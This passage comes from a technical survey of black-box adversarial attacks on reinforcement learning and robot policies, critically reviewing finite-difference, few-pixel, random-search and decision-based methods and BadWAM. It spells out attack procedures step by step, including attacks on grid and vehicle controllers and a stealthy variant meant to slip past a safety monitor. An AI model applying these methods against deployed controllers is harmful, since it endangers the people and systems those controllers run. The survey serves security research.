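The condition is very weak. If 5% of pixels have large slopes, a borderline pixel's neighbour needs only a more than 5% chance of having one too. This comes close to assuming the result, since searching next to large slopes helps if large slopes tend to lie next to each other. The proof also assumes that p₁ is the same in every round, however far the search has moved, and it doesn't account for neighbours that the attacker has already measured.

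Whether slopes cluster in a game policy has to be tested on game policies. In the 2019 version, Pan and colleagues illustrate the clustering with the gradient of a ResNet-50 classifier on a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has little in common with a Pong screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined gradient maps of game policies and called them generally poor for seeing what the policy attends to. They got clear maps by blurring a small region of the screen and measuring how much the policy's outputs changed. In Pong, the region that mattered was the agent's paddle as the ball approached, then the ball after a winning shot. This supports the idea that a policy depends on a few small areas, but it doesn't settle whether the single-pixel slopes in those areas are large and adjacent, since a blur changes many pixels together.

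Theorem 2 bounds the total error of the estimate. If the attacker has measured every pixel with a slope of at least θ, and S is the number of those pixels, then

‖ĝ − g‖₁ ≤ S·C·δ² + (d − S)·θ.

The left side is the sum of the absolute errors over all d pixels. The first term on the right is the central-difference error at the measured pixels, where C is one-sixth of a bound on the third derivative. The second term is the error from recording zero for the other pixels, whose true slopes are all below θ.

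The method can't guarantee the premise that the attacker has found every large slope. With 100 random starting pixels, the attacker has about an 80% chance of missing a given 4 by 4 patch entirely. Under the rightward rule, the attacker measures all of an isolated patch only if starting pixels land on the leftmost pixel of each of its four rows, which has about a one in 26 million chance of happening.

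The bound is also loose when the premise holds. If 5% of 7,056 pixels have large slopes, the second term is 6,703θ. If the 353 large slopes the attacker has measured are all close to θ, they add up to about 353θ, so the bound permits an error about 19 times their sum. The bound is useful only if the large slopes are much larger than θ.

### Results on the driving simulator

Pan and colleagues report the fullest comparison for TORCS.

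| Attack | Queries per frame | Reward at ε = 0.05 | Reward at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 571.4 | 571.4 |
| Exact gradient (white-box) | Uses the weights | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Substitute policy | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | About 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | About 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | About 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 |

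Full finite differences removed 98% of the reward at ε = 0.05, nearly as much as the exact gradient. Adaptive sampling removed 61% after ten rounds, which measured about 9% of the pixels, and 92% after 40 rounds, which measured a quarter of them. With the bound doubled to 0.10, ten rounds were enough to come close to full differences. Running 100 rounds takes between 5,900 and 6,100 queries, still under half as many as full differences need. In 2019 Pan and colleagues rated adaptive sampling "too slow" for real-time use, and in 2022 they rated it "slow", although the query counts had not changed.

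These results show that an attacker can defeat the TORCS policy with a quarter of the queries, but not that the adaptive choice of pixels was responsible, because no attack in the comparison uses the same number of queries on random pixels. If all slopes were the same size, moving a random quarter of the pixels by 0.05 would lower the loss as much as moving all of them by 0.0125. The Atari policies in the same work collapsed under full steps of 0.005, so a random quarter might have done well on TORCS too.

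The comparison also omits random directions. If every pixel had the same slope, using ten rounds' worth of queries on 617 random directions would lower the loss about 2.7 times as much as using them on 617 single pixels. To break even, adaptive sampling would need to find pixels with slopes about 2.7 times the average. It may well have done so on TORCS, but nobody has published the measurement.

Attacks on larger policies have since moved away from single pixels. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked robot policies that take camera images and written instructions and return only actions. They estimated a direction from random samples in the compressed space of an image-generating model and used it to shape a natural-looking patch in the robot's view. The patch achieved the attacker's goal in 86.0% of simulated trials on average. A baseline using natural evolution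 strategies reached 42.3%, barely above the 39.5% for an ordinary patch with no attack in it. Random directions therefore do not help much if the attacker samples them in the wrong space.

### Results on the games and the robots

The results on the other four tasks compare full finite differences with the exact gradient and with a substitute policy. The attacker trains the substitute in the same environment and with the same algorithm as the victim, without querying the victim.

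| Task | ε | No attack | Exact gradient | Substitute policy | Full finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257.1 | 3,447.6 | 2,149.7 | 6,173.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257.1 | 980.1 | 1,021.5 | 1,273.6 |
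| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061.4 | 1,703.0 | 1,736.8 | 1,731.2 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061.4 | 1,687.2 | 1,694.4 | 1,711.3 |

On Pong and Enduro, the attacks did as much damage at the smaller bound as at the larger one. On Hopper, every attack removed a little under half the reward at either bound.

The outlier is HalfCheetah at 0.005, where finite differences cut the reward by only 25%, compared with 58% for the exact gradient and 74% for the substitute. At 0.01, finite differences cut it by 85%, and the rewards under the three attacks were within 300 points of each other.

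A shortage of queries can't explain the weak result. The standard HalfCheetah observation has 17 numbers, so a full set of central differences takes 34 queries and should come very close to the exact gradient. The substitute also did more damage than the victim's own gradient, which is odd for an attack with less information. One possible reason is that the best perturbation for the one-step loss isn't the one that most reduces the return. Another is that rewards vary widely from run to run, but the published results don't include spreads to check this. The HalfCheetah figures at 0.005 are therefore a poor basis for ranking the three attacks. The jump from a 25% loss to an 85% loss when the bound doubles is more informative, because it suggests that a running robot can tolerate small torque errors up to a point and then fails abruptly.

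The robot rows in the table probably cover whole episodes, although the 2022 version labels their clean rewards as totals for the first 500 frames. The clean rewards for HalfCheetah and Hopper match the 8,257 and 3,061 that Pan and colleagues report in the 2019 version for episodes of 1,000 steps. The game rows do look like 500-frame totals. An undisturbed Enduro episode lasted 16,634 steps and earned 1,308, so the attack results for Enduro come from the first 3% of a game.

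Finite differences did not consistently outperform the substitute-policy attack, which needs no queries. They did clearly better on TORCS at 0.05, slightly better on Enduro, and about the same or worse elsewhere. Their main advantage is that they need only a policy that returns values and accepts repeated queries, whereas the substitute attack here relied on the victim's training environment and algorithm.

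### What the count of 14,112 leaves out

The count covers one image plane, but Pan and colleagues' Atari networks take four and the TORCS network takes twelve, according to the appendix of the 2019 version. Central differences on every TORCS input would require 2 × 84 × 84 × 12 = 169,344 queries per frame.

The attack may have used fewer queries by changing a single plane and leaving the rest alone. Or each query could have changed the same pixel in all twelve planes at once, which estimates the sum of their twelve slopes with as many queries as it takes to estimate one. Both would be reasonable, but the second forces every plane to move in the same direction, even where their slopes have opposite signs. Either way, the comparison with the exact gradient is fair only if the white-box attack had the same restriction.

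The twelve planes are probably four colour images with three channels each. If so, 14,112 queries wouldn't cover even the newest image, which would need 42,336. An attacker who can alter live images but not the policy's memory would need the larger number.

### Controllers with only a few inputs

Finite differences take little computation when the observation is a short list of numbers. *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2022) distinguishes two cases for controllers that use camera images. With a simulator of the whole system, finite differences are practical over the system's low-dimensional starting state but impractical over the image.

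Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, tested an attack on a deep Q-network that manages fuel in an electric delivery van with a small engine for recharging the battery. The van sends its state to the agent over a network, and the attacker alters it on the way. The state has seven numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1: time travelled, distance travelled, battery charge, fuel used, two GPS coordinates, and the current value of L_set, a setting for the expected trip length. The agent can change L_set by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10.

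L_set determines when the engine starts. After d miles, the engine runs if the battery charge falls below

100% × (1 − 0.9d / L_set),

with a ceiling of 60%. After 30 miles with L_set at 40, the engine starts when the charge is below 32.5%. If L_set is 50, it starts below 46%. So at a charge of 40%, raising L_set from 40 to 50 would turn the engine on. A value that is too high wastes fuel, and one that is too low can leave the van with a nearly empty battery.

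Wang and colleagues used central differences with δ = 0.0001 to estimate the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the agent's own preferred action. The attack uses this gradient to push the agent toward any other action, and takes 14 queries per decision. Averaged over 52 recorded delivery trips, the estimated gradient did nearly as much damage as the exact one. Attacks through a substitute agent did less damage than either, and the least when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm from the victim's.

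Wang and colleagues show the damage on two example trips, though they used gradient attacks rather than finite differences. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the perturbed agent burned 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip that needed some, a perturbation of 0.02 per input made the agent lower L_set when it should have raised it. On average, finite differences matched the kind of attack used on the 50-mile trip, so an attacker with 14 queries per decision could probably cause the same mistake.

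Wang and colleagues report averages, but they point out that their attacks don't make every trip worse. The loss targets any different action, whether or not it is harmful. The agent also seems to have been trained on the same 52 trips, so the study doesn't show how it would respond to an attack on an unfamiliar route. Because δ is tiny, the attack needs action values at close to full precision, and an interface that rounded them could defeat it.

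*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) used central differences to attack learned controllers for electricity grids. The attacker falsifies measurements such as customer demand and solar output, takes a small signed step, clips the result to the allowed range, and repeats. Each step takes two queries per measurement. In a voltage-control task, changes of up to 5% in demand and renewable generation took the grid outside its safe range "by more than 3 times compared to model-based counterparts".

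Their loss for continuous actions is the distance between the controller's action on the false measurements and its action on the true ones. The attacker can compute it from actions alone, without the critic that Pan and colleagues need. But the distance is zero at the true measurements and rises at the same rate in opposite directions, so central differences taken there cancel almost exactly, or completely if the controller is linear. The published algorithm starts from the true measurements, so the direction of its first step comes from the controller's curvature or from rounding error. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids the problem because the distance has a nonzero slope there.

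## How can an attacker search for a perturbation without estimating a gradient?

An attacker with score feedback can change the observation, query the victim policy, and keep the change only if the score moves in the right direction. This requires no gradient estimate, because the attacker only needs to know which of two scores is higher. The most thorough application to game policies is the attack by Qu and colleagues, which changes between one and ten pixels of an image.

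### An attack on a few pixels

The idea came from attacks on image classifiers. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found that changing one pixel could push 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class, but only 16.04% of ImageNet images, which are much larger. They searched for the pixel with differential evolution. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the attacker starts with 400 candidate pixels, each a list of five numbers for position and colour. The attacker randomly alters these lists to make children, then uses the classifier's output to choose between each child and its parent.

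For a policy, Qu and colleagues maximise the margin introduced earlier,

D = maxⱼ≠ₒ π(s + δ)ⱼ − π(s + δ)ₒ,

where o is the most likely action on the clean observation s, and π(s + δ)ⱼ is the probability of action j once the attacker has added the perturbation δ. If D is positive, some other action has a higher probability than o, so a policy that always takes its most likely action must do something else. The guarantee also covers the DQN victims, because the softmax that turns their action values into probabilities preserves order.

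The guarantee fails for a policy that samples its actions. If the perturbation lowers the probability of the original action from 0.55 to 0.49 and raises that of the only other action to 0.51, D is positive, but the policy still picks the original action 49% of the time.

The attacker describes each altered pixel by three whole numbers (column, row and change in brightness), so a perturbation of n pixels is a list of 3n numbers, however large the image is. The only limit on brightness is the range from 0 to 255, so a pixel can go from black to white. The coordinates refer to the shrunken 84 by 84 image, so the attacker must be able to write to the network's input and not just to the screen. They don't specify which of the four stacked images holds the pixel. The attack must either always use the same image or change the same position in all four, and changing all four would require rewriting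 the policy's memory.

A genetic algorithm then searches over these lists.

1. Draw ten candidates at random, query the victim with each one, and compute D.
2. Copy the two candidates with the highest D into the next generation.
3. Make eight more, four by crossover and four by mutation.
4. Query the new generation and go back to step 2. Stop at the first positive D, or after 400 evaluations.

Crossover cuts two lists at the same point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. For example, cutting (20, 50, 180) and (61, 33, 90) after the first number gives (20, 33, 90), a pixel at a position that neither parent had. Mutation adds Gaussian noise multiplied by 0.1. If that noise were added directly to pixel coordinates, it would almost never move a pixel after rounding to the nearest whole number, so the code probably works on numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. On that scale, 0.1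 corresponds to about 8 pixels or 25 brightness steps.

Suppose a policy gives "left" 0.60, "right" 0.30 and "stay" 0.10, so D starts at −0.30. The best of the first ten candidates might lower "left" to 0.52 and raise "right" to 0.38, for a D of −0.14. If one of its descendants gives "left" 0.45 and "right" 0.47, D is 0.02 and the search ends.

### What a few pixels did to Atari policies

Qu and colleagues attacked 24 pretrained policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR) and six Atari games (Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider). A2C and ACKTR, like PPO, train a network that outputs action probabilities. Every policy had the same architecture and 40 million steps of training. For each number of pixels from one to ten, they report the mean and spread of 30 runs, in which they attacked only the frames where the policy was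 more certain of its action than average.

On Breakout, changing one pixel cut the reward of all four policies by more than half. Changing two pixels reduced the DQN policy's score on Qbert from about 10,000 points to 0. On most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to defeat the policies almost completely. On Space Invaders, the A2C policy scored higher than the DQN policy without an attack, but its reward fell faster as the number of changed pixels grew.

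These results are stronger evidence that the policies are fragile than that the genetic algorithm searches well. Qu and colleagues compared two ways of starting it, at random and from the previous attacked frame's solution, but didn't compare it with random guessing. One pixel can take 7,056 positions and 255 new brightness values, which gives about 1.8 million candidates, and 400 evaluations cover roughly one in 4,500 of them. Whether guessing would succeed depends on how many candidates work. If 12 of the positions flip the action at any new brightness value, 400 random guesses find a successful change about half the time. With 70 such positions, they find one 98% of the time. Two pixels give about 1.6 trillion candidates, but a larger share of them may well work, since a pair succeeds whenever one of its pixels would flip the action alone and the other doesn't interfere.

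Later work on classifiers suggests that the choice of search does matter. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used random search to change a few pixels, and reports that this outperformed every competing attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including white-box attacks. If the same holds for policies, the results from 2019 understate what an attacker can do with 400 queries.

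### Random search on image classifiers

Random search keeps one candidate instead of a population. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such method, SimBA, which takes under 20 lines of code. The attacker picks a random direction that it hasn't used before, such as one colour value of one pixel, and adds a fixed step along it. If the probability of the original class falls, the attacker keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it leaves the input unchanged along that direction.

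In the three-input policy from earlier, for example, the first action leads by z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5s₃, which is 0.2 at (0.1, 0.2, 0.4). With a step of 0.06, the attacker makes the following queries.

| Query | Change tried | z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.20 | Starting point |
| 2 | Raise s₁ | 0.32 | Reject |
| 3 | Lower s₁ | 0.08 | Keep |
| 4 | Raise s₂ | 0.02 | Keep |
| 5 | Raise s₃ | 0.05 | Reject |
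| 6 | Lower s₃ | −0.01 | Keep; the action flips |

Central differences also needed six queries here, plus one to submit the result. For each direction, the search uses one query if its first guess at the sign is right and two if it is wrong, an average of 1.5. Guo and colleagues measured between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per direction.

SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries to make a ResNet-50 classifier mislabel an ImageNet photograph, and it succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 images. On the same test, the bandit method, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, averaged 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%. When SimBA changed the image in broad, smooth waves of brightness instead of single pixels, its average fell to 1,283 queries. Either adding or subtracting a wave lowered the correct label's probability in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for single pixels. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's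 commercial image-labelling service, which returned only the top labels and their scores. Using up to 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50, they removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

SimBA never returns to a direction, so it can't undo a step that later turns out to be a mistake. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) improved SimBA by using a substitute model to help choose pixels, but some attacks still failed. The paper tentatively attributes these failures to a cold start and local minima.

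*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random changes that can overwrite each other. The attacker first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set at random to +ε or −ε. The attacker then repeatedly picks a random square of the image, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the margin between the original class and its nearest rival shrinks. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and get smaller on a fixed schedule. On an 84 by 84 game image, the first square would be 19 pixels wide, much larger than the ball in Pong.

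With a bound of 0.05 on ImageNet, Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 and succeeded on all 1,000 images, while the bandit method averaged 727 and failed on 1.4%. On a third classifier, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone usually sufficed. The shape of the changes accounts for much of the efficiency. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and gave each its own sign, the ResNet-50 average rose from 73 to 401 queries. They attribute this to convolutional networks processing images patch by patch, since a square contains the most complete patches of any shape with the same area.

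### Random search on policies

Guo and colleagues suggested in 2019 that their method might work on policy networks, but few researchers seem to have tried it. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) review 32 studies published up to February 2026 and find that differential evolution dominates. They cover only computer vision and chose their search terms partly to exclude robotics, so the review can't show how often anyone has attacked a policy this way.

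Huang, Jin and colleagues directly tested SimBA and Square Attack as baselines for *SEBA*. The victim policies controlled simulated robots from 84 by 84 colour images. The perturbation bound was 8/255 (about 0.03), and each figure below is the mean reward over ten random seeds. The white-box attack takes 20 exact-gradient steps per frame.

| Task | No attack | White-box attack | SimBA, 400 queries per step | Square Attack, 202 queries per step |
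|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 52 | 183 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 69 | 752 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 33 | 258 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 3 | 871 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 5 | 652 |

SimBA outperformed Square Attack, the reverse of what the classifier results would predict. SimBA did more damage than the exact gradient on four of the five tasks, while Square Attack had no effect on Reacher Hard. SimBA had about twice as many queries, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 3 and 871.

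SimBA's success is also hard to explain. If it changed single colour values, 400 queries could alter at most 400 of the 21,168 inputs (under 2%) by 0.03 each, while the white-box attack could change every input by that much using the gradient. SimBA could reach every pixel if it used smooth waves instead. The two attacks may also have optimised different proxies. These victims return a vector of torques, so there is no class probability for a search to lower, and the main text of *SEBA* doesn't give the score that the two searches compared. Huang, Jin and colleagues also ran both as baselines for their own attack, which did more damage than either on every task. The table is good evidence that a simple search can severely disrupt an image-based controller with 400 queries per step, but weak evidence about which search is better.

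### Search compared with gradient estimation

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (September 2026) still classifies SimBA and Square Attack as random search, separate from methods that estimate gradients. A direct comparison on the same game policy would be the best guide to choosing between the two approaches, but none of the studies described so far includes one. *SEBA* has no gradient-estimating attack among its baselines.

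Search has the clearest advantage when the attacker may change only a few pixels. A slope describes the effect of a slight change to a pixel, so it is a poor guide to what happens when the pixel goes from black to white. Measuring every slope of one 84 by 84 image also takes 14,112 queries, compared with Qu and colleagues' limit of 400. If the attacker may change every pixel a little, estimating slopes can work better. In the idealised case from earlier, where all 7,056 slopes have the same size m, 200 queries along random directions lowered the loss by about 670εm. With the same 200 queries, SimBA changes about 133 single pixels and lowers the loss by 133εm. By this arithmetic, SimBA doesn't catch up until about 4,500 queries. Searches that use squares or waves try to avoid this limit by changing many pixels with each query.

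Rounded scores harm a search less than they harm gradient estimation, because a search tests steps of the size it may keep. With the three-input policy and a service that prints three decimals, a probe of 0.0001 on s₁ did not change the printed score. But the search's first two accepted steps lower the printed probability of the first action from 0.550 to 0.520 and then to 0.505. A search also needs only the order of the scores, so with two actions it makes the same choices whether it reads probabilities or logits. If no candidate changes the score, they all tie and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

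Some defended classifiers have gradients that mislead an attacker even though small changes still fool the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such network, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An exact-gradient attack restarted 100 times reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, and the bandit method reduced it to 32.4%. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%, but SimBA only to 75.8%. Avoiding gradients was therefore not enough, and the changes the attacker proposed at each step mattered more.

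Gradient estimation copes better with noisy scores than a search that keeps its best score, because that score may be a lucky reading. The luckiest of 400 equally good candidates scores about three standard deviations too high, and the search then rejects any real improvement smaller than that. It may also stop at a false positive D. An attacker can spend extra queries rechecking promising candidates. Gradient estimation averages over many random directions, which cancels some of the noise automatically. In the attack that Han and colleagues ran on robot policies, each random direction is weighted by its loss minus a baseline, so even a bad candidate helps to set the direction of the step.

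A search needs more queries as the input grows, but not always in proportion. In targeted attacks, SimBA averaged 322 queries on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs each, and 7,899 on ImageNet images. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image has 49 times as many inputs, but the attack took only about 25 times as many queries. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two datasets also differ in their number of classes. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a more pessimistic convergence bound for a variant of their attack. If the squares cover a fixed share of the image and nothing else changes, the bound implies that the number of steps must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

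In a few-pixel attack, random guessing takes the same number of queries on an image of any size, as long as the share of positions that can flip the action stays the same. The fall from 68% to 16% between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suggests that this share shrinks as images grow, at least for a single pixel. Atari inputs, at 84 by 84, are between the two in size, and policies with larger camera images may be much harder to defeat by changing one pixel.

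## What if the policy returns only an action?

The attacks by Pan and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues require action values or probabilities, so neither works without modification against a game program that shows only its moves. Robot controllers, which return a vector of torques, remain much easier to attack.

### Discrete actions: labels that don't move

The three-input policy from earlier picks its first action at (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), where that action leads by z = 0.2. Raising or lowering any one input by 0.01 leaves z between 0.18 and 0.22. If the policy returns only its chosen action, all six queries return the same action, so all three estimated slopes are zero. A search that keeps improvements also makes no progress, because no single change of 0.06 flips the action.

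Decision-based attacks need only a model's final choice. The attacker starts from an input that already changes the action, however much it differs from the real observation, and moves it towards that observation.

Suppose the attacker finds that (0, 1, 0) makes the policy choose its second action. Along the straight line from there to the real observation, z rises from −1 to 0.2, so the action switches somewhere in between. The attacker queries the midpoint, sees which action the policy returns, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats. After eight queries, the attacker reaches (0.083, 0.334, 0.333), where z is −0.0016 and the policy still chooses the second action.

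At that point small probes work. Raising s₁ or s₃ by 0.01 brings back the first action, so both have positive slopes. Raising s₂ by 0.01 changes nothing, so its slope isn't positive. The attacker now has the sign of every slope and can take a signed step from the real observation, which flips the action once the bound exceeds about 0.057, the same threshold as with scores. This took 12 queries, including one to check the starting point, while central differences on the scores took six.

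### What decision-based attacks cost on classifiers

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective method of this kind for large image classifiers. It starts from random noise that the classifier labels differently from the original photograph. At each step, the attacker moves the image sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance to the original the same, and then moves it slightly towards the original. The attacker keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The sideways step shrinks when far fewer than half of these moves keep the wrong label, and grows when half or more do.

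On ResNet-50, this attack produced perturbations about as small as those from the best gradient attacks, but it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. It needed far fewer queries to reach a barely visible perturbation.

HopSkipJump uses the rejected moves as well. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the current altered image and the original.
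2. Query B random directions u around that boundary point, and average φ·u, where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average points roughly along the gradient.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to the binary search.

B is 100 in the first round and 100√t in round t. A thousand queries therefore pay for about five rounds.

The table shows the median, across test images, of the largest change to any input value (on a 0-to-1 scale) when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

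| Queries per image | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.023 | 0.262 | 0.057 |
| 5,000 | 0.105 | 0.008 | 0.234 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.007 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises Euclidean distance instead of the largest change. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen label, are much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump still needed a change of 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

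A label carries only one bit, yet it loses surprisingly little information at the boundary. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximate formula for the cosine between the label-based estimate and the true gradient. For n queries exactly on the boundary of a policy with d inputs, it reduces to

cosine ≈ √(0.64n / (0.64n + d − 1)),

where 0.64 is 2/π. With d = 7,056 and 200 queries, the cosine is about 0.13. Two hundred score queries in mirrored pairs give 0.12, because each direction takes two of them. One-sided score differences give 0.17. Most of the extra cost of labels is in reaching the boundary and returning to it every round. The estimate also describes the gradient there, which may differ from the gradient near the real observation.

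Later methods reduce the number of queries used to find the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating the boundary along either. If a perturbation of a given size changes the label in only one direction, the attacker keeps the direction that changed the label.

### No test on a game policy

Nobody seems to have published a test of a decision-based attack on a reinforcement learning policy. The survey by Schott and colleagues lists five such attacks, all from image classification. It lists only the query attacks by Pan and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues as adapted to reinforcement learning and aimed at the policy's immediate decision, and these all need scores.

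Game policies may be easier targets than classifiers in one respect. The attacker can often start the search from a recorded frame of the same game that produces a different action. Two frames of Pong are also much closer together than two random photographs. An attacker with a fixed bound can stop as soon as the perturbation fits inside it, without looking for the smallest one.

But the bounds in this literature are tight, such as the 0.005 and 0.01 that Pan and colleagues used on Atari. On CIFAR-10, whose images have fewer than half as many inputs as an 84 by 84 frame, the median attack took 20,000 queries to get down to 0.005. If a policy behaved like a classifier, meeting those bounds could take thousands of queries or more per frame. Policies may well be more fragile than classifiers, though, since some lost most of their reward when a few pixels changed.

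An attacker can also avoid querying for labels by training a substitute policy. Zhao and colleagues trained one from recorded episodes, using only the agent's observations and actions.

### Continuous actions: the action is the signal

If the three-input formula gives a motor torque instead of one action's lead over another, the attacker gets the same three slopes as with scores. A signed step of 0.06 then changes the torque from 0.20 to −0.01, which reverses the motor.

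A real robot has several joints, so the attacker must reduce its action to a single number to optimise. The usual choice is the distance between the perturbed and clean actions, which Chen, Arnold and colleagues used for power-grid controllers.

A large change in action isn't always harmful. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* tested an attack that maximises the change in action, using exact gradients, on simulated robots trained with PPO. On Hopper, the attack cut the reward from 3,168 to 1,505, compared with 2,915 under random noise. On Walker2d, it cut the reward only from 4,620 to 4,469, about the same as random noise, although another attack with the same perturbation bound cut it to 914.

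### BadWAM: 17 queries per plan

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) is the fullest recent test of this approach. It attacks world-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, output a sequence of robot actions, and also learn to predict future images. At run time, the action-only model predicts just actions, the joint model predicts actions and future images together, and the IDM model first predicts the future and then works out the actions from it.

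These models are not reinforcement learning policies. Li and colleagues used released checkpoints for the action-only model and trained the other two, and all three are built on a large pretrained video generator. Training reduced errors in the actions and the predicted video, without using a reward. It made ten passes over a fixed dataset for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and five for RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The attack works the same way on any function from images to actions, but these models may be more or less fragile than a policy trained by trial and error.

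The robot executes part of each action sequence, looks again and asks for a new one. Each time it does, the attacker intercepts the camera images and searches for a perturbation:

1. Query the clean images once and record the action sequence.
2. Draw one random direction u, with every entry +1 or −1.
3. Query the images moved by 0.02 along u and by 0.02 against it, and measure how far each action sequence is from the clean one.
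4. Move every input value by 0.02 in the direction that gave the larger difference, and clip the total change to 0.06.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been eight updates, and use the best perturbation found.

This takes 17 queries per replanning step. The bound of 0.06 applies to inputs scaled from −1 to 1, so it corresponds to about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker sees neither the reward nor whether the robot succeeded.

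With a single random direction u per update, the sign of the estimated gradient is either u or −u, so each update adds or subtracts a random pattern. This is a very poor estimate of the gradient. A LIBERO input has 224 × 448 × 3 = 301,056 values, and the expected cosine between this pattern and the true gradient is about 0.002.

Even so, the attack did a lot of damage. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed over 800 simulated episodes on LIBERO or 1,000 on RoboTwin. The stealthy version also penalizes changes to the predicted future, in case the owner uses that prediction as a safety check.

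| Benchmark | Model | No attack | Attack on actions | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Action-only | 96.5 | 43.1 | – |
| LIBERO | Joint | 98.1 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| LIBERO | IDM | 98.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| RoboTwin | Action-only | 92.1 | 84.4 | – |
| RoboTwin | Joint | 93.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| RoboTwin | IDM | 92.9 | 75.4 | 76.5 |

The drop from 96.5% to 43.1% is the largest of the six. It is also uneven, with 42.5% of the LIBERO tasks falling to a success rate of 25% or less. On RoboTwin, the same model lost less than eight points. The two versions of the attack differ by one or two points, which is within sampling error for this many episodes.

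Much of the damage occurs without any search. Random noise with the same bound left the joint model at 71.0% success on LIBERO and the IDM model at 75.2%, so noise alone accounts for over 70% of the drop in both cases. Li and colleagues give no noise figure for the action-only model in their discussion, so the share there is less clear. The effect of query count also suggests that the search contributes less than the noise. Going from one perturbation query per replanning step to 32 lowered success from 67.8% to 60.3% on the joint model and from 72.1% to 65.9% on the IDM model. A useful control would be to draw 16 random patterns and use the one that changes the actions most, but *BadWAM* doesn't include it.

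A white-box attack did more harm, reducing the two models' success rates to 49.2% and 52.8%, although it computed only one perturbation at the start of each episode. The 17-query attack is therefore well short of the worst case. The perturbation bound mattered more than the number of queries. In tests of the stealthy version, the success rate stayed at about 97% with a bound of 0.01 and fell to 0% with a bound of 0.20.

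Li and colleagues also report that perturbations transfer between models. Perturbations optimised on one model left another at between 64.1% and 70.8%, 2.6 to 4.7 points weaker than a direct attack. But they were only about four to seven points more effective than random noise on the same targets, so the transfer result is weaker than it looks.

The stealth result is modest too. At similar attack strength, the penalty reduced the average change in the predicted future from 14.01 to 13.04, or about 7%. It reduced the change on nearly every task, but a monitor that could detect the ordinary attack might also detect this one.

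These experiments ran in simulation, where the robot waits for the search to finish. The search took 2.6 to 2.8 seconds per replanning step with one perturbation query and around 30 seconds with 32. Li and colleagues say these times include heavy record-keeping, so a faster version should be possible.

### Other attacks on robot models

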